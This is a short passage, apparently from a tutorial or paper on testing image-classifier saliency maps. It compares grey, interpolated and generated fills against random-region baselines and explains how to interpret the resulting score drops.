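|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Interpolation | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Generated | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The grey fill produces the largest drop, but filling a random region with grey produces most of the same drop. The generated fill produces a smaller drop but gives better evidence for the map. If the intervals for all three differences exclude zero, the map has probably found something that the classifier uses. If the map's advantage over random regions disappears with one fill, the filled pictures may show why. The generator may have painted the heron's head back, or the grey patch itself may have changed the answer.
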